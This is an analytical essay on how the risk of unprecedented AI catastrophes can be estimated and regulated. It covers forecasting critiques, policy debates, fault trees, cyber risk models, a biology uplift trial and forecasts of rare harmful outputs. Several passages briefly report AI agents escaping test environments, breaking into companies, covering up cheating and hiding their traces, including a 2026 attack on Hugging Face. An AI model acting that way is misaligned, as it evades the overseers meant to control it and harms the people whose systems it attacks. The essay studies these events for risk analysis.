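The fourth step is also too strong. A government that rejects a precaution may believe the risk is real but small, or that the precaution would not work. Its decision implies that the risk is below some level, not that it is zero.

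Psychology also does not show whether people overestimate or underestimate the risk. Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity* (2026), quote James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis: "We tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones." His example is that people wrongly think of airlines as more dangerous than cars. Yudkowsky's account implies that the public will underestimate the risk of an AI catastrophe because nobody remembers one, while Hammitt's implies that the public will overestimate it because AI is unfamiliar and seems out of people's control.

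### Where a probability could come from

Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to the last step. They do not object to forecasting as an academic exercise, but they argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept, and "an expert said 10%" is not one. A tipster at the Kentucky Derby need not give reasons because anyone can ignore the tip, whereas a company cannot ignore a law that stops it from releasing its models openly. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore ask where the number came from and see only three possible sources.

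One basis for estimating a risk is past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who are called a reference class. The insurer has to choose which drivers to include, but that choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, points out that a Greek exit from the eurozone could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For human extinction through AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think that none of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people could control it.

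A forecaster can also work from a theory. Of the real risks, asteroid impacts come closest to being predictable this way. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress or of how governments will respond to it. Some researchers have estimated when AI might match people by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but even a correct date would not show whether people would lose control of AI.

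The remaining method is personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as a way to avoid explaining an estimate. They note that forecasters' estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI differ by orders of magnitude. Bostrom himself wrote that an assessor must allow for the chance that the analysis is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that the final figure must be a guess, since no model can calculate the probability of its own failure.

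A forecaster might still earn trust by being right about other things. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, which a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus wrote in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, argues that stated probabilities make people accountable, because readers can see who keeps predicting AI progress correctly. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for AI progress. Their essay, republished in 2026 in AI as Normal Technology as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, mentions that Narayanan advises a large panel of AI forecasters and values its work. But they doubt that skill at forecasting progress carries over to forecasting extinction. An excellent record on elections would not be a good reason to believe someone who announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year.

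They also argue that a forecaster with a good record could still habitually exaggerate small risks. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. On a mixture of likely and unlikely events, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better score. Under another common scoring rule, it would take about a trillion.

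These numbers are so large because ordinary events dominate the total score. Someone who looked only at the small probabilities would need far fewer forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events, and the true chance of each is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, which by the rule of three is enough to show that 1% was too high. People could therefore detect gross exaggeration of small risks in general, but not whether a forecaster who is careful about dam failures, for example, is equally careful about AI.

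Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons to expect forecasters to exaggerate the risk. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who fear it may be more likely to take up forecasting. One popular scoring rule infinitely penalizes anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so unsure forecasters do well to choose the upper end of their range. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they hold that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict other people's freedom. That may be a sound rule for who has to persuade whom, but it is not evidence that the risk is small.

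The asteroid example also narrows the objection. Narayanan and Kapoor accept estimates of how likely an impact large enough to end civilisation is, though no one in recorded history has seen one. A risk can therefore be estimated without a precedent if people understand the process behind it well enough. Some AI catastrophes come closer to this standard than others. Estimates for a pandemic engineered with a model's help can draw on records of epidemics, knowledge of laboratory work and tests of how much the model helps. The objection is strongest for a takeover by superintelligent AI, because there is much less to base an estimate on.

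### What a range can decide

People who cannot justify a figure of 3% or 0.3% may still be able to justify a range, or a judgement that one danger is greater than another. Critics of AI forecasts make such judgements themselves. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who considers present systems very far from such dangers, has ranked two risks, at least one of which has no track record. He told Broad and Metz that if he had to worry about either an AI or a virus escaping and killing millions, "it is no contest. The worry is the virus."

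A range is often enough for a decision, because a precaution is worth its cost once the risk exceeds a certain level. The break-even probability is:

cost of the precaution ÷ (cost of the disaster × share of the risk it removes)

The table applies this to a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. All of its figures are invented.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Share of the risk removed | Worth it if the yearly risk is above |
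|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory incident reports | $50 million | 1% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Outside testing and stricter security | $5 billion | 10% | 1 in 200 |
| A halt to the most capable models | $1 trillion | 50% | 1 in 5 |

Someone who could say only that the yearly risk lies between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 should support the reports and reject the halt. They would need better evidence only to decide on testing and security. Someone who opposes the reports because of their cost must believe the risk is below 1 in 2,000 or dispute another figure in that row. The shares in the third column are also hard to estimate, and a larger disaster would lower every threshold. If the disaster cost $100 trillion, the halt would be worthwhile at a yearly risk above 1 in 50.

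Narayanan and Kapoor similarly want governments to choose policies that suit a range of possible risks and do some good even if the risk is negligible. But they also maintain that restricting AI development would probably *increase* the risk of extinction. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay in their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. He also thought policies should do good on balance if the risk turns out to be high.

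They could answer that judging whether a policy raises or lowers a risk is easier than putting a number on the risk. That is often true. A doctor can know that smoking makes a patient more likely to get cancer without knowing the patient's exact chance. But safety researchers can give the same answer when they claim that AI threatens humanity more than asteroids do. Both comparisons need evidence, and neither side can dismiss the other's merely because it lacks a precise figure.

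### Telling a serious risk from a fantasy

None of the argument's five steps is specific to AI. An alien invasion would also be too large to learn from by trial and error, and it has no track record. If the argument required governments to prepare for every imaginable disaster, it would be useless.

The argument for estimating risks without a track record requires only an estimate, and the estimate for an alien invasion can be extremely low. Problems arise when someone multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous loss. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of eternal damnation justifies believing in God. If extinction would prevent a quadrillion future lives, a one-in-a-trillion chance of it counts the same as 1,000 certain deaths, so almost any extinction scenario becomes urgent.

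Counting only people who are alive today avoids most of this problem. With eight billion people, a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction amounts to less than one-hundredth of an expected death, while a one-in-a-thousand chance amounts to eight million. The argument for taking AI risk seriously therefore doesn't depend on counting trillions of future people, although some of its supporters do count them. It still requires a reason to think the chance is nearer one in a thousand than one in a trillion.

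Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026) recommends examining the actual route to a catastrophe and the assumptions behind it. Its two writers, who have spent much of their careers separating real environmental risks from apocalyptic claims, expect that new risks will usually resemble old ones. One way to examine such a route is to list its steps and ask which of them people have already observed.

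| Claimed disaster | What people have observed | What nobody has observed |
|---|---|---|
| Alien invasion | Nothing | Aliens, their arrival or their hostility |
| A pandemic engineered with a model's help | Natural pandemics that killed millions; states that made biological weapons | A model's help making the difference between a failed attempt and a pandemic |
| AI agents that escape control and kill many people | Agents that left their test environments, broke into companies and covered up cheating | Agents that resist a determined shutdown and obtain the means to kill |

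Both AI disasters are better supported than the alien invasion. The pandemic depends on fewer unobserved steps than the takeover, which is a reason to take it more seriously, though the number of steps does not show how hard each one is. The Breakthrough Journal writers see little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face attack acted of their own volition. They are still concerned, because criminals and governments could use the same tools, and software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

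Historical analogies are weaker evidence, because they can show that a kind of failure is possible but not how often it happens. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that its author wrote with extensive help from AI, lists thirteen ways in which superintelligent AI could go wrong and matches each with past cases in which a similar pattern did serious harm.

People who make a serious claim about a risk should be able to name a result that would lower their estimate. For example, if novices with access to the best AI models did no better at laboratory work than novices without access, the estimated risk of an engineered pandemic should fall.

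### Priority for documented harm

Some researchers would object even to a well-founded estimate, because they think the argument about future catastrophe harms people now. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Three days later, DAIR (2023), a research institute that Timnit Gebru founded, published a reply by Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The open letter had cited their 2021 paper on the dangers of language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots".

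They objected that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, including exploiting workers, taking data to build commercial products, spreading synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They also disliked the phrase "powerful digital minds", because it makes the software sound responsible for what it does. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote. Mitchell made the moral objection more sharply in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023): "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

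Documented harms have practical advantages as a basis for policy. A worker with post-traumatic stress from filtering a model's violent output can describe what happened, and a court can order her employer to pay her compensation. A legislature can pass a law, wait two years and check whether fewer workers fall ill. If it passes a law against an event that has never happened, the event will probably not happen in those two years either, so nobody will know whether the law helped. Present victims also often have little influence, so a debate about everyone's future can easily leave them out.

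However, requiring a harm to have victims before anyone acts would leave the first victims of every new harm unprotected. Gebru and her colleagues do not require this. They point out that their 2021 paper proposed watermarks to distinguish synthetic media from real media, the year before ChatGPT was released. They could see the mechanism in earlier, weaker systems and recommended a precaution before the harm became widespread. They disagree with safety researchers about how far ahead one can reason this way.

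In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim that warnings of catastrophe divert attention from AI's immediate harms. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, they showed some participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat and others headlines about its immediate harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

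This is good evidence that the public can worry about both, but much weaker evidence about legislatures, newsrooms and research funders, which have limited time and money and may well have to choose. Miranda Bogen, chief technologist at the Center for Democracy & Technology, described one way this might happen in Mother Jones' *OpenAI hacking fiasco exposes "deeply insufficient" system to protect the public* (2026). She thought the rhetoric about the Hugging Face attack was "very overblown", since OpenAI had removed the safeguards and was testing its system's ability to hack. She also said that talk of very advanced capabilities gives companies "airtime with decision-makers". Nobody seems to have measured how much attention this takes away from other causes.

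People can worry about future AI systems without excusing the companies that build them. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* (2026), by a columnist who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, argues that a company can be responsible for its models' behaviour without fully controlling them. The Hugging Face attack had an identifiable victim and a company that could be held responsible, and it was also the kind of event that safety researchers had warned about. Anyone who wants to hold developers accountable for what their agents do can use both the argument about company responsibility and the researchers' warnings.

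### The demand for evidence before regulation

The dispute now affects when politicians decide to regulate AI. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a broader predecessor of the state's current AI safety law. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Newsom vetoed the bill and said that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". But Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, reported that he had also said the public could not wait for a major catastrophe, and pointed out that ideally nobody will ever have evidence of one.

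Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that setting the standard of evidence too high leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Existing evidence is biased towards what is easy to measure, what has happened before and what companies choose to disclose. For example, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause.

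The paper's main precedents are tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when industries called for more research to delay regulation. To show the similarity, it prints three statements without their subjects and invites readers to guess the source of each. They come from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about smoking in 1965, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the letter to Newsom.

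The statements are hard to tell apart, but the evidence behind them differed. By 1965, researchers had followed large numbers of smokers, and the US surgeon general had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer. The industry was disputing an existing record of deaths. The smoking researchers' position was closer to that of people who study AI discrimination than to that of people who fear an AI catastrophe. Yet Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, then an adviser at Stanford University, who dismissed regulation of AI discrimination because there had been no "massive evidence" of it. A very high standard of evidence can therefore work against both groups.

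Fossil fuels are a closer match, because most of the damage still lay in the future. But climate scientists could calculate the effect of carbon dioxide from well-tested physics, the kind of theory that Narayanan and Kapoor find missing for AI. The precedents are also all cases in which the warnings proved right. In 1968, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the following decade, and they did not. Still, as the precedents show, a demand for more evidence can be a delaying tactic, so it helps to ask who is making it and what evidence they would accept.

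Casper and colleagues ask this about *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani, Narayanan and fifteen others. The article says that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policy. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen had ties to companies that regulation might affect, including Meta, and that the article had not disclosed those ties. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties do not make the argument wrong. If Bogen is right about airtime, companies can also gain from describing their products as dangerous, not only from denying the danger.

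### Rules that produce evidence

Governments may act too late if they wait for better evidence of AI risks, but may choose badly if they act early. The International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of scientists led by Yoshua Bengio, calls this the evidence dilemma. In their Carnegie report of November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and their co-authors describe it as a choice between entrenching ineffective policies and leaving society exposed to serious risks. They attribute the dilemma to the speed of AI development, since a study of one model may be out of date by the time a law based on it takes effect.

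Casper and colleagues try to resolve the dilemma by distinguishing two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, as ingredient bans do in the food industry. Process rules govern how they do it, as compulsory nutrition labels do. Poor understanding of a risk can be a fair reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt a disclosure rule sooner, because disclosure would improve that understanding.

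Casper and colleagues list 15 goals of the second type, including registration of the most advanced models, risk assessments by outsiders, protection for whistleblowers and compulsory incident reports. In February 2025 they judged that the European Union fully met nine of these and the United States only one, a government institute for AI safety. Without such rules, a company may have good reason not to look for problems. They quote legal advice that warns firms against writing about dangers in internal documents, because an opposing lawyer could later use an engineer's email about a risk in court.

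Developers may object that this paperwork is a burden and a first step towards bans. Casper and colleagues answer that large developers have already promised to do much of it, and that if lawmakers later ban something because of the information, the evidence will have served its purpose. That seems right for the largest companies. The paperwork would be a heavier burden for a small firm that fell under the rules by accident, and disclosure helps only if somebody has the time and skill to read the reports.

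The two camps largely agree here. In 2023, Gebru and her colleagues called for laws requiring companies to document and disclose their training data and model designs. Most of those who wrote the 2024 article have since argued that policy should help produce evidence faster as well as respond to it. They want testing before release, more public disclosure, monitoring of harms after release and legal protection for outside researchers. They count AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control among the risks with only partial evidence so far, and they treat experts' disagreement about these risks as a reason to investigate.

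The Carnegie report presents California's SB 53 as a law of this kind. The law relies on companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and gives the government the means to check. But such a law can miss an important event, as SB 53 missed the Hugging Face attack, if it defines a reportable incident too narrowly.

Governments can also agree in advance on what would make them act. Transformer recommends "if-then commitments", under which a developer must introduce certain protections if a model turns out to have a certain capability. If a model could replace an expert adviser on biological weapons, for instance, the developer would have to keep the model from giving that advice and protect it from theft. Until tests find the capability, the developer only has to plan and keep testing. People who disagree about whether the capability will ever appear can still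 support the same rule. However, somebody would still have to estimate which capabilities are dangerous enough to justify the protections.

### What the critics changed their minds about

Narayanan and Kapoor have long opposed drastic AI policy. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) treats AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control without drastic intervention. They revised part of this view after the break-ins of 2026. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), they admit that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

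They think their central claim, which they call the continuity hypothesis, has held up. According to this hypothesis, AI systems will misbehave in visible and fairly harmless ways well before they can do so catastrophically. The agents of 2026 fit this description, since they were poor at hiding their traces and far from causing serious harm. If the hypothesis is true in general, it undermines the first step of the argument for estimating, because people could learn by trial and error. The break-ins support it for agents that escape control, although OpenAI took days to connect the Hugging Face attack with its own test. The break-ins are not evidence about an engineered pandemic, where the first visible failure might be the outbreak.

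Kapoor and Narayanan now recommend urgently strengthening defences against hacking, because they think there is enough evidence to start without waiting for certainty. Judging from what current systems can do, they think agents might soon make large-scale attacks possible, though this has not yet happened. They still reject the idea that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself, and want governments to identify specific dangers, such as biological weapons and military AI, and defend against each.

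Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that societies spend too little on preventing catastrophes. AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026) cites a 2019 international report that warned of a respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people. The report put the cost of adequate preparation at $1 to $2 per person a year in most countries. Governments never carried out most of the recommendations that at least 11 high-level panels have made since the 2009 influenza pandemic. They neglected pandemics even though pandemics have the reference class and numerical estimates that AI extinction lacks. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that voters reward spending on relief more than spending on prevention. If so, better estimates of AI risk would not be enough to make governments act on them.

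## How unprecedented risks are estimated

Analysts estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster with a risk model, which breaks the disaster into steps and combines the probability of each. They can measure some of these probabilities by testing AI systems. For steps they can't measure, they rely on forecasts by experts or by people with a good forecasting record.

### Event trees and fault trees

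Engineers can use an event tree to estimate the risk to a town from a dam that has never failed. The tree starts with an event that could set off a disaster and shows what might happen next, branching wherever a safeguard could work or fail.

| Step | Where the figure comes from | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A storm fills the reservoir | Rainfall records | 1 in 50 each year |
| The spillway gate fails to open | Tests of the gate's parts | 1 in 200 |
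| The town does not evacuate in time | Evacuations of similar towns | 1 in 10 |

Multiplying the three figures gives 1 in 100,000 a year. Engineers can calculate this without any record of such a flood because they have separate records of each step.

A fault tree works backward from a failure to its causes. The gate stays shut if its motor breaks, or if the mains power and the backup generator both fail. When any one cause is enough, analysts add the probabilities, which is a close approximation if they are small. When a failure needs several causes at once, analysts multiply the probabilities. If the motor fails 0.4% of the time, the mains 5% and the generator 2%, the gate fails 0.4% + (5% × 2%) = 0.5% of the time, or the 1 in 200 shown in the table.

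The separate rates come from observation, but the way they are combined is an assumption. A storm that fills the reservoir may also bring down power lines. If mains power fails in half of such storms, the gate fails 1.4% of the time. If the storm also floods the roads and half of all evacuations come too late, the yearly risk is about 1 in 7,000. That is 14 times the original estimate, although every figure in the table was correct for ordinary weather.

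A tree also contains only the paths its builders thought of. If they leave out the possibility that an earthquake cracks this dam on a dry day, they in effect give that path a probability of zero.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The best-known use of these methods is the Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. A team led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen analysed two American plants in detail, before any large commercial reactor had melted down. As mentioned earlier, the study estimated the risk at about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. Its summary compared the danger to the public from 100 reactors with the danger from falling meteorites.

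In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis approved of the study's method but concluded that its margins of error were far too narrow. The group could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. The data were often thin, some of the statistics were questionable, and nobody knew how to quantify failures that shared a cause. The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island.

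That accident supported part of the study. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the rupture of a large pipe, which had been reactor designers' main worry. Three Mile Island involved both a small leak and operators' mistakes, so the trees were a good guide to how a reactor might melt, whether or not the study's estimate of how often this would happen was right.

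Half a century of operation has not settled that figure either. American power reactors have run for about 5,000 reactor-years with one core melt. At the study's rate, the chance of at least one melt in that time was about 22%, so the record is consistent with that rate. But one melt in 5,000 reactor-years is also consistent with any constant rate from about 1 in 900 to 1 in 200,000 reactor-years.

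The worldwide record looks worse for the study. In roughly 20,000 reactor-years, five large reactors have melted down: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The study's rate implies about one meltdown over that period. If the five meltdowns were independent, the chance of five or more would be about 0.4%. If Fukushima counts as one accident, because one tsunami caused all three meltdowns there, the chance of three or more accidents is about 8%. Chernobyl's design was also very different from those of the plants Rasmussen's team examined, though the Fukushima reactors closely resembled one of them. Whether the study looks refuted therefore depends largely on how one treats common causes, the weakness the Lewis group had identified.

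### Risk models for AI

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has adapted these methods to AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates a risk by multiplying three things: how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events, the probability that the sequence runs to the end, and the harm if it does. Its companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies this method to nine kinds of cyberattack, including ransomware against small companies, in which criminals steal or lock up a firm's data and demand payment.

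The calculation starts with scores on two sets of hacking tasks. In October 2025, the best AI systems could solve 55% of the tasks in one set and 12.5% in the other. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and used the scores to choose the hardest task these systems could handle. They then asked nine cybersecurity experts to imagine criminals with an AI system that capable. The experts estimated how many criminals would attack, how often, how likely they were to get through each stage of an attack, and how much damage a successful attack would do. For comparison, the researchers had estimated the same quantities for criminals without useful AI, mostly from older crime statistics.

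Each expert gave a best guess and a range, discussed the answers with the others, and estimated again. A computer then repeatedly drew a value from each range, multiplied the values, and recorded the yearly loss. The average loss was higher with the AI systems of 2025 than without AI, and higher still with a future system that could solve every task.

The starting figures for criminals' earnings and success rates have some basis in observation. But Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data connect a puzzle score to the number of successful attacks, which is why they needed experts. One expert's figure for criminals with AI was a third of the figure for criminals without it, perhaps because the expert had overlooked the starting value. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

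The ransomware estimate required up to 50 judgements from each expert per round, so the researchers used an AI model to simulate five experts for the other eight kinds of attack. When they compared the two approaches on ransomware, the simulated experts' probabilities were close to the human ones, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the quantities are multiplied. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack were each 70% lower, the final figure would be about 37 times smaller. In the ransomware comparison, the human experts' estimate of the added risk was in places more than ten times the simulated one.

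In two of the nine cases, spying by the most capable governments and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the expected harm. The simulated experts reasoned partly that unreliable AI tools might hinder attackers. But part of the apparent reduction came from the method. The simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the starting data, and where a few huge losses make up much of the average, cutting off the top of the range lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same.

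Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that experts could see which step they disagreed about. Cybercrime risk models can also be checked against actual losses. If a model predicts a tenfold rise and yearly losses hardly change, something in the model is wrong.

An estimate of the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe cannot be checked against past incidents. Murray and colleagues estimate how much AI multiplies an existing level of crime, but that level is zero for an attack nobody has ever attempted, so an analyst has to supply an absolute number of attackers instead. The researchers regard entirely new kinds of attack as outside the scope of their method.

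Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, offer a broader procedure for finding hazards, tracing the paths from each to possible harm, and recording the assessor's reasoning in a workbook. According to Murray and colleagues, it estimates the probability of a harmful scenario as:

P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if someone misuses it)

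Expressing likelihoods in broad bands avoids false precision, but the bands widen when assessors multiply probabilities together. If an assessor multiplies three probabilities and knows each only to within a tenfold range, the product could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range. A result of "between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000" may accurately reflect what the assessor knows, but it would include both risks that justify expensive precautions and risks that do not.

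### Measuring one step in a laboratory

Experiments can replace some of the guesses. One quantity in a model of an engineered pandemic is how much an AI system helps an unskilled person do the laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this with a randomised trial, the design medical researchers use to test drugs.

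In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a lab in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Participants received goals, an equipped lab and an inventory that included irrelevant materials, but no protocol or technical instruction. Three core tasks represented the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus.

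| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The main result shows no benefit from AI, but it rests on only nine successes, four of them in the AI group. If AI made no difference, each success was about equally likely to come from either group, and exactly four would come from the AI group about 25% of the time. If AI doubled a person's chance of success, that result would occur about 10% of the time, and if AI tripled it, about 4%. The likelihood ratios compared with no effect are therefore about 0.42 for doubling and 0.16 for tripling. Someone who had considered doubling and no effect equally likely should now give doubling a probability of about 29%. The same calculation for tripling gives about 14%.

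The partial results were more favorable to AI, with the AI group getting further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled evidence from all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main analysis, which they had planned in advance. The AI models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

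Suppose an analyst believed that, without AI, the yearly chance of a successful attack by an unskilled person was 1 in 10,000. Multiplying by the pooled range would give a chance with AI of between about 1 in 13,500 and 1 in 3,800. The trial considerably narrows the estimate of AI's effect on novices, since it makes a tenfold effect look very unlikely. But it provides no information about the 1 in 10,000 baseline, or about whether AI would encourage more people to try.

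It also leaves out parts of the step itself. The participants did not have to acquire materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, and the DNA they had to assemble was simplified. They were novices, so the result does not show how much AI could help a trained biologist. The AI models are also more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case for advanced AI.

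AI appeared to help novices much more in tests on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% on a set of biology tests. An analyst who relied on those results would have expected far more successes in the laboratory than there were. Risk models tend to use test scores because they are plentiful and easy to collect, but the tests don't measure practical laboratory skills such as keeping cells alive.

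### Predicting rare outputs from small samples

A company might ask a new AI model a thousand dangerous questions, see it refuse every time, and then release it to people who ask billions of questions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for estimating the risk of harmful answers that are too rare to appear in the company's test.

Their method depends on the fact that an AI model can answer the same question differently each time. A question that produces a refusal in one test may still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions. The researchers measure that probability, p, for every test question and look at how it rises among the riskiest ones. They convert each p into a score:

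s = −ln(−ln p)

A higher p gives a higher score. Extreme value theory, the statistics that Cirillo and Taleb applied to wars, suggests that for many distributions the share of questions above a high score falls in a regular way. On a logarithmic scale, it follows a straight line. If one question in n scores above s, then:

ln(1/n) = a × s + b

The researchers find a and b by fitting the line to the ten highest scores in the test. Rearranging the two formulas gives the probability for the riskiest question in n:

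−ln p = c × n^(−k)

where k = −1/a and c = e^(b/a). Because a is negative, k is positive, so p rises with the number of questions.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 questions, the riskiest 1 in 100 each have at least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a dangerous answer, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least a 1 in 10,000 chance. Then −ln p, where p is that minimum chance, falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. The formula predicts that it will fall by another third each time the number of questions grows tenfold.

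| Riskiest question in | −ln p | Chance of a dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (predicted) | 6.1 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (predicted) | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (predicted) | 2.7 | 1 in 15 |

Jones and colleagues could test their predictions by generating more data, which researchers who fit curves to wars cannot do. They had an AI model write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 questions, they predicted how risky the riskiest question would be in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time in tests that extrapolated from 900 questions to 90,000.

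The remaining predictions could be very far off. Across all the settings, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they could lead a company to release a model that it should have held back. A simpler method, which fitted one curve to all the questions instead of only the riskiest, underestimated the risk 72% of the time.

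For most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability that the AI model would produce one particular sentence, because that takes little compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can give the same dangerous information in many other words. The paper introduces a way to measure harmful answers in general that takes less compute, and reports that an innocent rewording of a question can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

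That sensitivity matters because the formula assumes that people will ask the same kinds of questions after release as the company asked beforehand. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the questions change. Ordinary users' questions may change slowly enough for the assumption to hold, but someone determined to get a dangerous answer will keep adjusting the question until something works. The longest extrapolation they checked in these tests was from 100 questions to 90,000. Going from 1,000 to a billion would be a millionfold extrapolation, and they did not have the resources to check whether the line stays straight that far.

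Even a perfect prediction would cover only the point at which a model produces a harmful answer. The laboratory trial suggests that someone who has such an answer can still run into many problems when trying to use it.

### What forecasters expect

Analysts ask people to estimate the overall risk and the steps that nobody can measure. The largest careful attempt to do this for human extinction was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. It brought together specialists in various dangers and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on forecasting questions that are settled within a year or two. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at about 0.38%.

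In 2023, the research project AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about the risk of human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. When the question covered AI advances in general, the median answer was 5%. Other researchers were asked only about cases in which people had failed to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it, yet the change in wording doubled the median estimate.

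In the 2022 tournament, participants spent months reading and answering one another's arguments, and the organisers paid for persuasive ones, but the superforecasters and experts hardly changed their estimates. One reason is that most of them had nothing new to learn. To raise a superforecaster's estimate from 0.38% to 3%, the experts would have needed evidence about eight times as probable in a world heading for extinction as in one that is not. They mostly had arguments about what superintelligent AI would do, and how convincing those arguments seem depends on the same judgement that already divided the groups.

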